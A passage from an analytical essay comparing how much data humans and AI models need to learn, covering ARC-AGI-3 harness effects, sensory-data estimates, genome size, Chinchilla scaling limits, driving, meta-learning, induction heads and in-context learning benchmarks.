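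These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and controls what it can remember. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
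| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the standard scores. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, but the adapter is closer to how a person plays because it keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6. In one game, no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept. Its earlier low score was therefore partly due to losing its reasoning between moves.

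Changing how the models worked made an even larger difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write down each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without this method and 95 per cent with it, using the same weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and a harness designer can study them. *Schema* (2026), a later paper on the method, notes that the 25 public games have 183 levels in total, so the gain does not rest on just a few puzzles.

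Like EMPA, this method builds a model of the game, tests it and plans with it. But Tsividis and colleagues had to give EMPA a language for describing games, whereas the newer models had learned to program during training and could write many kinds of rules. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being set up for it. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

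The models learn each game without changing their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the clearest description of how this works, for a system that scored 75.6 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Its agents try short runs of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. They adapt quickly through in-context learning and written notes rather than continual learning.

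### Whether the games favour human eyesight

A common objection to ARC is that its puzzles draw on human visual priors. A person looking at a grid sees shapes and notices at once when one moves, while a model may receive the same grid as 4,096 colour codes with no list of objects. The designers limited the puzzles to core knowledge because everyone has it, but people apply that knowledge with a visual system that evolved for the purpose and has had years of practice. Dubey and colleagues found that seeing objects matters a great deal, since hiding which parts of the screen were objects was the most damaging single change they made.

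*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the objection by rebuilding five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short text strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the private games, cleared every level of all five. People also no longer had the efficiency advantage they had on the original games.

Some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial, so the rebuilt text versions were not exact copies and may have been easier. Five public games are also a small sample to compare with the private ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the model's early difficulty came from the form of the games rather than from having to discover unknown rules.

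The foundation disagrees that perception was holding models back. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97 per cent with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, although it received the same frames. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could extract what it needed from the grid when it had the right tools. But the Duke harness let the model write code to search and transform its record of past frames, which is a way to work around weak vision. The model could in principle read the grids, but it may still have been at a disadvantage compared with people, who don't need code to see an object move.

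By November 2026 the best models had overcome any such disadvantage. The objection now matters mainly for interpreting the earlier scores, which many people took as evidence of a general human advantage in learning.

### How far matching the task matches the prior

Giving people and machines the same task equalises the rules, the instructions and, with some care, the number of actions, but their prior experience remains as different as before. Learning to drive, another popular comparison, has the same problem because human learners already have many years of experience seeing and moving.

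Limiting the task to core knowledge does not fix this. Two learners may both know that objects persist, but one may use that knowledge automatically while the other has to work it out from columns of numbers. Text can favour models instead, because they have read far more than any person. A neutral format may not exist, so researchers learn more by changing the format and seeing how much the ranking changes, as *DiG-bench* did.

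Practice before the test is also hard to control. The people in San Francisco came in without preparation, and the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. But developers had months to study the public games and could train models on large numbers of similar ones, as the foundation had warned in March. A model trained this way would resemble one of Harlow's monkeys late in its training. It would really learn a new game quickly, but mostly because of what it had learned from earlier games.

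The experiments that changed learners' prior knowledge are therefore more informative than those that only compared scores. People were 11 times slower at a game without its visual cues, and a program with built-in assumptions about objects and goals learned about as fast as people. Both results suggest that prior knowledge is a major cause of people's speed. Neither shows how much of that speed comes from the learning process itself, because nobody can give an adult and a network the same prior experience. To measure that, researchers would need at least an estimate of how much data each learner had received before the test.

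## Estimates of how much data each learner has received

Language is the easiest part of a person's experience to count. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumed that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 200 million words in 18 years. He put the training data of the leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Ignoring the small difference between words and tokens, the gap is

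10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

Patel rounds this up to nearly a million. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists training sets of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those figures imply a 75,000-fold to 200,000-fold gap.

These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because the two learners do not reach the same level. A trained language model knows something about medicine, law and many programming languages, and an 18-year-old knows only a small part of that. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply". The BabyLM models allow a fairer comparison because they learn from about as many words as a child hears, and they still fall short of people. Children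 also receive other kinds of data, which might account for part of the gap.

### Adding the senses

A child learns most of what a word means before hearing it. In the LessWrong post's example, a child who hears "zebra" already knows about animals, horses and stripes, and only has to learn the name. A model that learns from text alone has to work out a word's meaning from the words that appear around it.

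Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, estimated the size of this extra supply in 2024. He multiplied the two million fibres of the optic nerves by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in its first four years:

2 million × 10 bytes × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a language model trained on that set.

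The LessWrong post revises three of LeCun's numbers. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human optic-nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second rather than LeCun's 10 bytes. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds little information. Training sets have also grown. The table extends both calculations to age 12.

| | LeCun's figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
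| Data per fibre | 80 bits a second | about 10 bits a second |
| Multiplier for the second eye | 2 | 1.2 |
| Visual data by age 12 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Training text, at 16 bits a token | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Visual data ÷ text | about 170 | about 4 |

The last figure depends on how one counts text. People can predict much of any sentence, so a token carries only about 4 bits of new information. Counting text that way raises the ratio to 15. But successive views of a room are also highly predictable, and the corrected figure accounts for only part of that repetition.

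Other estimates are further apart. Patel thinks a person takes in tens or hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data from birth to adulthood. A commenter on the LessWrong post used a paper's estimate that the senses gather a billion bits a second, and offered the resulting total as an upper bound. The next table puts all of these estimates on one scale, assuming 400 million waking seconds by age 18 and 16 bits a token.

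| Estimate | Tokens by age 18 | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Words only (Patel) | 200 million | 200,000 times less |
| Words and senses (Patel) | tens to hundreds of billions | tens to thousands of times less |
| Vision, corrected rate | 300 trillion | 7.5 times more |
| Vision, LeCun's rate | 4,000 trillion | 100 times more |
| All senses, upper bound | 25,000 trillion | 600 times more |

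The corrected figure for vision is at least 300 times Patel's figure for all the senses, and the upper bound is more than 80 times the corrected figure. The estimates differ so much because they count different things. The upper bound counts what the sense organs pick up, and the corrected figure counts what the optic nerve passes on. Patel does not explain his conversion, but it works out at between 25 and 2,500 tokens a second. Nobody knows how much of any of these streams the brain uses for learning. Depending on which estimate is used, a person has received anywhere from 200,000 times less data than a language model to several hundred times more.

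### Blind, deaf and deafblind people

Patel replies that blind and deaf people lack much of this data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, made the same point in a comment on the LessWrong post. He estimated, without checking the figures, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as others except at tasks that need a missing sense.

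This is good evidence against relying on the raw count, because if losing 99 per cent of the bits leaves general ability about where it was, most of those bits are not necessary for it. It is weaker evidence that experience outside language matters little, because half a per cent of the corrected visual rate is still about 60,000 bits a second, or the equivalent of 1.5 trillion tokens by age 18. That is thousands of times the number of words a person encounters, and 4 to 10 per cent of a training set of 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

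Many deafblind people could see and hear early in life. Helen Keller, for example, lost both senses at 19 months. By then, at the corrected rate, her eyes had sent her brain about as many bits as it takes to store 15 trillion tokens of text.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults, but he doesn't estimate how many they take in. A deaf child whose parents sign may see about as much language as a hearing child hears, so the argument is strongest for deaf people who learned to sign late.

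Byrnes argues that anyone who counts what a sighted person sees should also count the images and video in a model's training data, which the figures above leave out.

### What fits in the genome

Evolution is another possible source of data. Zador describes it as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. It has run for hundreds of millions of years on quadrillions of individuals, which is far more experience than any training set contains. But an animal can inherit only what fits in its genome.

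The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte for each base pair. Both figures are small compared with the terabytes that a leading language model's weights take up.

The brain's wiring would take much more space. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the cell at the other end of a synapse means picking one out of 100 billion, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits:

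10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing the connections in a human brain would require about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. A genome can list every connection only in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their possible connections would take up less than a thousandth of its genome.

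The wiring rules that Zador thinks mammals inherit can be much shorter than the network they produce. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. The cortex may consist largely of one small circuit repeated many times, which would also need few instructions. Experience then fills in the details. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make maps therefore seems innate, but each map depends on the place the rat explores.

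Zador concluded on a slide from one of his talks that "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." If he is right, the third step of the argument from animals is false, and engineers should copy what animals start with.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without training. They used a network with about 600,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 weights, represented the genome. It took the labels of two units in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the result, then used the small network to set the large one's initial weights.

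The large network recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any further training, compared with 10 per cent with random weights and about 98 per cent after full training. With an even smaller "genome", compressed more than 1,000-fold, the network still recognised 79 per cent.

The experiment shows that a short description can encode a skill, but it is less clear whether it can encode the ability to learn quickly. The researchers hoped that the digit network would quickly learn to recognise clothes, but it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. They did find a benefit on more complex tasks. Their compression is also far short of the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain would need.

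The small size of the genome therefore does not rule out a short prior that greatly reduces the data an animal needs, just as EMPA's built-in assumptions about games greatly reduced the data it needed.

### Inherited goals for learning

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, thinks evolution's main contribution was the brain's loss and reward functions. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* (2025), he argued that AI researchers favour mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word, while evolution may have built many specialised ones that switch on at different ages. Together these would form a curriculum, setting what each part of the brain learns and when.

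He drew on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and an older part that steers it with innate responses. Fear of spiders shows how the two could work together. The older part has a crude visual system that detects small, dark things moving quickly towards the body and triggers a flinch. Another group of cells learns to predict the flinch from the brain activity just before it. These cells receive signals from the cortex, which represents the world in much more detail. After some experience, the word "spider" or the thought of a spider's web can trigger the fear, though no ancestor's genome encoded either.

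The genome would only have to specify the detector, the flinch and the cells that predict it. Patel observed that a reward function can be one line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little room.

Marblestone's main evidence comes from catalogues of cell types in the mouse brain. The steering areas contain many specialised types, while the cortex has fewer and repeats them. He takes this to mean that the genome uses much of its capacity to specify innate circuits in these older areas. The evidence fits his theory but does not show that those circuits make learning faster. He calls the importance of loss functions a personal hunch.

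Experiments with machines partly support the idea. Changing the reward helped the machines in the virtual chambers, though they still did worse than the chicks. The LessWrong post cites game-playing programs that received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set. But those programs practised far longer than any person does, so a better reward can make a task learnable without making the learner nearly as efficient as an animal.

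### Skills that evolution never trained

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are good at seeing, hearing and moving. He told Patel that by the age of five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, even though young children spend most of their time at home and see little variety. He does not think evolution explains ability in mathematics or programming, because human ancestors had no use for either. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

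The argument is stronger than the ones from rats and food because it is about skills for which nobody could have inherited a specific prior. But people could still have learned a prior. Someone who takes up programming at 18 already knows a language and arithmetic and has years of practice at following instructions, much as Harlow's monkeys had already seen hundreds of pairs of objects before they were given a new one.

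One of Sutskever's examples doesn't account for earlier experience. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100. Both do well in competitions, and he and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. He compared today's models to the first student. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that some people simply have "it", but earlier experience might be a large part of "it".

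People also receive the results of other people's learning. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on traditional skills, such as a ten-step method that makes a poisonous bean safe to eat. One person could hardly discover the method alone, but a child can learn it from an elder in a day. Students of mathematics and programming likewise learn in a year what took others centuries to discover, in notations designed for human readers.

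This reply has a weakness too, because language models inherit the same culture. They have been trained on more textbooks than any student has read, so culture alone cannot explain why a student would need fewer. Culture could give people an advantage only if teaching suits human learners better than it suits models, or if a teacher who notices a student's mistakes provides something that a book does not.

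Sutskever's argument therefore counts against a specific inherited prior for mathematics but not against a general one. The same problem arose with the rats that learned from a single lever press. It is also hard to say where a general prior ends and a learning process begins. If people inherit a good set of loss functions, as Marblestone proposes, they have inherited a better way of learning. Sutskever thinks machines could have it too, since people show that it is possible. He allows for one obstacle, that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

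### How far a bigger network could close the gap

The brain may also need less data because it is larger. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses, and the LessWrong post estimates about 150 trillion. The post compares its figure with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for one of the largest language models, which would make the brain about 15 times larger. Counting a synapse as one weight is a guess. Imitating a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network with five to eight layers, but Byrnes argues that much of the neuron's complexity may do nothing useful.

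Larger networks do learn more from each token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team trained to test its conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how many weights or tokens are added, and A, B, α and β are constants. Adding weights shrinks the second term, and adding data shrinks the third.

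The formula gives a limit on how much data a bigger network can save. Start with a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a 1 per cent increase in one requires a 1 per cent cut in the other. At the best split, neither change would lower the loss, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split in full and notes that α and β are about equal in practice, so the two terms are about equal as well. Substituting for the size term, the avoidable part of the loss is

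A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now let the number of weights grow without limit. The size term disappears, and a smaller amount of data, D′, can leave the model with the same loss as before:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D ÷ D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.3392 and β at 0.2849. With those values, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5. A network 15 times larger, like the brain in the LessWrong post's comparison, would need about a quarter of the data. Patel, who puts the maximum reduction at roughly tenfold, concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

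Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the first team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values for the constants are 0.3478 and 0.3658, which give a similar saving of about 7.

The shape of the formula is a more serious concern, since it adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this causes errors when a model is very large for its data or very small for it, and an infinitely large network is the extreme case. They fitted a formula that raises the sum of the two terms to a power, which lets size and data interact:

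L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The limit is the same, because the extra exponent applies to the whole sum and drops out when the two losses are equal. Videau and colleagues' fits of both formulas imply savings of 2.6 to 14 times across the two datasets they used.

None of these fits includes a model near the size of a brain. The largest model in the Skaling study had 25 billion weights, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further the predicted runs are from the runs used to fit it. Even so, the formula would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for size alone to explain a 50,000-fold difference in data.

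The limit also assumes that only the size of the model changes, but a different way of training could save data that extra weights could not. The LessWrong post reports that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as one pass over four times as much. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a group of models with 18 billion weights in total that learned from 100 million tokens, about as many as a child hears. Their combined predictions were as good as those of a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The team reached this tenfold saving within a few weeks of starting the project. Companies have had little reason to use such methods because new text has been cheaper than extra computing.

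Byrnes thinks repeated passes are irrelevant when comparing people with today's models. A person replaying a memory is not paying attention to the world, so in his view replay takes the place of new data instead of adding to it. This is a fair objection to using repeated passes to explain human efficiency, but it does not matter to an engineer with limited data and plenty of computing power.

Finally, the formula describes how well a model predicts ordinary text on average. It gives no information about fast adaptation, such as how many examples a trained model needs in its input to use an unfamiliar notation correctly. The average also hides how expensive the last improvements are. With the Chinchilla constants, halving the data term takes about 11 times as much data:

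2^(1/0.2849) ≈ 11

Much of a model's training data goes into small gains at the end of training, so comparing total amounts of data is a poor way to judge efficiency unless the learners reach the same level of performance.

### Learning to drive

Learning to drive is the most popular example in these debates because a teenager seems to learn quickly. Patel estimates that it takes about 20 hours of practice, and Sutskever, citing LeCun, says 10. But a 16-year-old has already been awake for about 93,000 hours, many of them spent cycling, crossing roads or sitting in a car.

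Patel includes those years and still finds that the companies building self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The mileage in the LessWrong post allows a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and Tesla owners have covered about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised system. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour:

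| Experience | Hours | Compared with a 16-year-old's waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Driving practice | 20 | 0.0002 times |
| Waking life to age 16 | 93,000 | 1 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 6.7 million | about 70 times |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 330 million | about 3,600 times |

Tesla's figure falls within Patel's range, and Waymo's is well below it. Tesla's ratio would be about 17 million if we counted only the 20 hours of practice, so including the learner's earlier life removes most of the gap in this example.

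Neither mileage is a count of training data, because the companies do not train on every mile and the cars drove many of them after the system already worked. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which the table leaves out. The two learners also face different standards. A teenager has to pass a test, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, whereas a driverless car has to handle rare dangers from its first day on the road, and learning about rare events takes a lot of driving, whatever the method.

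Another explanation, from the LessWrong post, is that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at half a byte each. That is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. If driving follows a scaling law like Chinchilla's, a smaller network needs more data to perform as well.

According to the formula with the Chinchilla constants, if a model that makes the best use of its computing budget is shrunk to a fifth of its size, it needs about 27 times as much data to reach the same loss. If it is shrunk more than about 10 times, the size term alone exceeds the original avoidable loss, and no amount of data is enough. This supports the post's view that each car's computer limits how well the car can drive. However, the constants come from language models, and nobody has shown that driving follows the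 same curve.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with a company's whole training set, and says he never relied on that comparison. He instead imagines giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving with a little instruction. He says no known method would produce a human-level driver this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

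The post agrees that some ideas are missing, particularly about how to learn a general model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but disagrees that the method would be easy. The method might need far more computing power than anyone has tried, and the resulting network might not fit in a car. The post gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied driving, could learn to drive as well as a person. Such a network would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

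Nobody has run either experiment at that scale, so the disagreement is about a prediction. Byrnes's version is still the better comparison because it gives both learners a similar amount of experience, as the controlled-rearing studies did with chicks, but it does not give the machine what a person inherits. If the machine failed, the cause could be a worse way of learning or the absence of the wiring rules and reward functions that Zador and Marblestone describe.

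## Machines made to learn from one example

Engineers have built many systems that learn quickly, though at narrower tasks than that of Byrnes's imagined driver. None learns strictly from scratch. EfficientZero V2 comes fairly close, but it needs two hours of play. Like Harlow's monkeys, machines that learn from one example must already favour the right kind of rule, and they get this preference from earlier training or from their designers.

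### Starting weights that are easy to adjust

Meta-learning was the main approach in the 2010s. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used it to search for starting weights from which one or a few ordinary updates would be enough. Their method has two loops. In the inner loop, the program takes one small task T, such as telling five unfamiliar characters apart, and makes one update from a handful of examples:

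θ′ = θ − α × slope of L_T(θ)

Here θ stands for the starting weights, L_T for the loss on the task and α for the step size, so this is plain gradient descent. The outer loop then tests the adjusted weights θ′ on new examples from the same task, adds up the losses over many tasks, and changes the starting weights to make that sum smaller:

θ ← θ − β × slope of Σ_T L_T(θ′)

The program takes the outer slope with respect to the starting weights, θ, so it scores those weights by how well the network does after an update rather than before it.

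Finn and colleagues used sine waves to compare meta-learning with ordinary training. Each task was a wave with a different height and starting point, and the network had to predict the curve from a few points on it. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way was given contradictory answers for the same input, and it could not fit a new wave from a few points. The meta-learned network fitted one from five points. Even when the points all came from one half of the range, it filled in the other half because it had learned that the curves repeat.

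On Omniglot, the meta-learned network identified a new character from one example 98.7 per cent of the time with five candidates and 95.8 per cent with twenty. It was much less accurate on photographs. After training on 64 categories, it chose correctly among five new ones 48.7 per cent of the time when given one photograph of each. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning a conventionally pretrained network reached 28.9 per cent.

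A single update can also draw on a lot of experience. A simulated cheetah learned to run at a new speed after one update, but that update used 20 attempts of 200 steps each, or 4,000 actions.

The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, as they did for the monkeys. The network adapted quickly but did not learn continually, because it returned to the same starting weights before each new task. The same was true of the hippocampal model of Kowadlo and colleagues, because they cleared its fast store after each test and its slow store did not learn during the tests.

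### How a model uses something it has read once

Large language models adapt quickly without any update to their weights. They are transformers, which handle text as a row of tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the ones before it. For every token, the network computes a query, which works like a search term, a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content filed under that label. It compares the current token's query with the earlier keys and turns the match scores into shares:

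share of token *j* = exp(match_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(match_k)

Suppose one of 1,000 earlier tokens scores 12 and the rest score 0. Since exp(12) is about 163,000, that token gets about 163,000 ÷ 164,000, or more than 99 per cent, of the attention. A single occurrence can therefore determine the output, even among many other tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traced a simple kind of in-context learning to pairs of attention heads. Suppose a text mentions a character called Tavo Brint once, and "Tavo" appears again later. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the one after it, so "Brint" is marked as following "Tavo". At the second "Tavo", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches that mark and makes "Brint" the likely next word. This works even on names that never occurred in training, because the induction head relies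 on the match and not on what the words mean.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes induction heads forming in a network with just two attention layers and one unit in each, which learned to label an item from earlier pairs of items and labels. Standard training produces induction heads without anyone designing them. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply, and small models lose in-context learning when researchers disable them. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, so the small circuit explains only part of how a chatbot uses an example.

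### The kind of training that produces fast learners

Language models can learn from their input, although nobody set out to train them to do so. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of this ability in the training data. They showed transformers sequences of eight Omniglot characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to label. A character's label usually stayed the same throughout training, so a network could do well by slowly memorising labels in its weights.

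The test for in-context learning used two characters the network had never seen, with four examples of each. The labels 0 and 1 were assigned at random every time, so the network could get the answer only from the sequence. The test for learning in the weights used a familiar character whose label appeared nowhere in the sequence.

Networks became better at learning from the sequence when:

- the same character tended to recur within a sequence, as a rare name recurs within one news story;
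- there were more characters and each was rarer, with 1,600 working better than 100;
- a character could have several labels, but kept one of them within a sequence;
- people's drawings of the same character varied more.

Most of these changes made the networks worse at storing labels in their weights. The harder it was to memorise, the more the networks relied on their current input. The monkeys that practised on varied problems showed a similar pattern.

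One kind of data let the same network both memorise characters and learn them in context. In this data, a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the proportions that words have in natural languages. The network memorised the common characters but never the rare ones, which it looked up in its input. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, failed to learn in context from the same data with the same number of weights.

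A transformer's ability to learn quickly comes from slow training, and it depends on both the model's design and the data. This is good evidence that engineers can produce fast adaptation with ordinary gradient descent. But the tasks, such as matching a new character to a labelled example, were much simpler than learning a job.

### Learning from a manual

In an early test of a harder task, researchers gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and asked them to translate. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compared parts of the book and found that its translated example sentences helped the models of the time more than its explanations of the grammar.

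*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can learn rules from a text. Experts wrote 500 texts containing knowledge that a model could not have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or the manual of a fictional drone service. Some texts altered real facts, so a model had to follow the text over what it had learned in training. Ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Models solved under 1 per cent without the texts, so nearly all their successes came from reading them.

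The scoring makes these figures look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model met each criterion nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would solve

0.9^16.6 ≈ 17 per cent

That is the average score, so it is consistent with models using most of what they read and missing a detail or two. The models usually had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or the text supplied with it, mostly to explicit statements. It also tried twelve methods for helping a model use the text, and they did little better than giving the model everything. By October 2026, the best published result for any method was 28.1 per cent, again with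 GPT-5.1, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026).

Models did worst on CL-bench when they had to work out a law from experimental records or simulated environments instead of reading it. They solved only 11.8 per cent of these tasks. Working out a law is closer to what an animal does in a new maze. It also resembles playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the best models now match people who finish. A player can test a guess at once in those games, while a model on CL-bench has to rely on the evidence it is given.

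GPT-5.1 is a year old, and newer models score higher on similar tests. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that the top score on another test of following a long manual, with the same all-or-nothing marking, rose from 21.9 to 36.2 per cent when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Finding something in a long input, by contrast, is nearly a solved problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text and asks for a particular one. Astra scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. On texts of up to a million tokens it scored 96.3 per cent, up from its predecessor's 73.8.

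### Why models do not keep what they read

A model that learns a manual during one conversation can't use what it learned in the next, because its weights do not change in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, explained why this is hard to fix. An engineer could update the weights after every conversation, but Javed said that training a whole model on one sample harms what it has already learned, which is another case of catastrophic forgetting.

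The usual protection is to pool data from many users. Cursor, a code editor, regularly retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. That model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and all of them are used to train it on the same thing, which suggestions people accept. Javed objects that he might want to teach his own copy something specific, and one person cannot supply that much data.

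Javed contrasted this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. Their recovery shows that a brain can replace a sense it has relied on for decades, but the learning is slow.

### How many times a model has to see a fact

Several experiments measure how often a model must see a fact in training to store it in its weights. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many documents in a model's training data mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. As the number rose from about 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25 per cent to more than 55 per cent. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents may also be easier to guess, so this comparison cannot show exactly how much each extra document helps.

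In *Physics of Language Models*, a series that began in 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li avoided that problem by training models on made-up biographies with random birthdays, cities and employers. When each biography had only one wording, a model could recite it but usually failed to answer a question about it, however often the text appeared in training. When training included several versions with different wording and sentence order, the model answered nearly every question. In a later experiment, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

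The same kind of model can answer a question about a biography it has read once, if the biography is still in its input. The weakness is specific to learning in the weights, where models seem to need variety as well as repetition. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies this to research, arguing that today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it, and that the original paper alone would not have been enough.

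### Patel's comparison of weights and working memory

Patel put a number on the contrast while interviewing Karpathy in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away*. He took Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, which trained on 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

In use, the model keeps the key and the value of every token it has read, so that later tokens can search them. This store is called the KV cache. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and in each one it stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, at two bytes a number:

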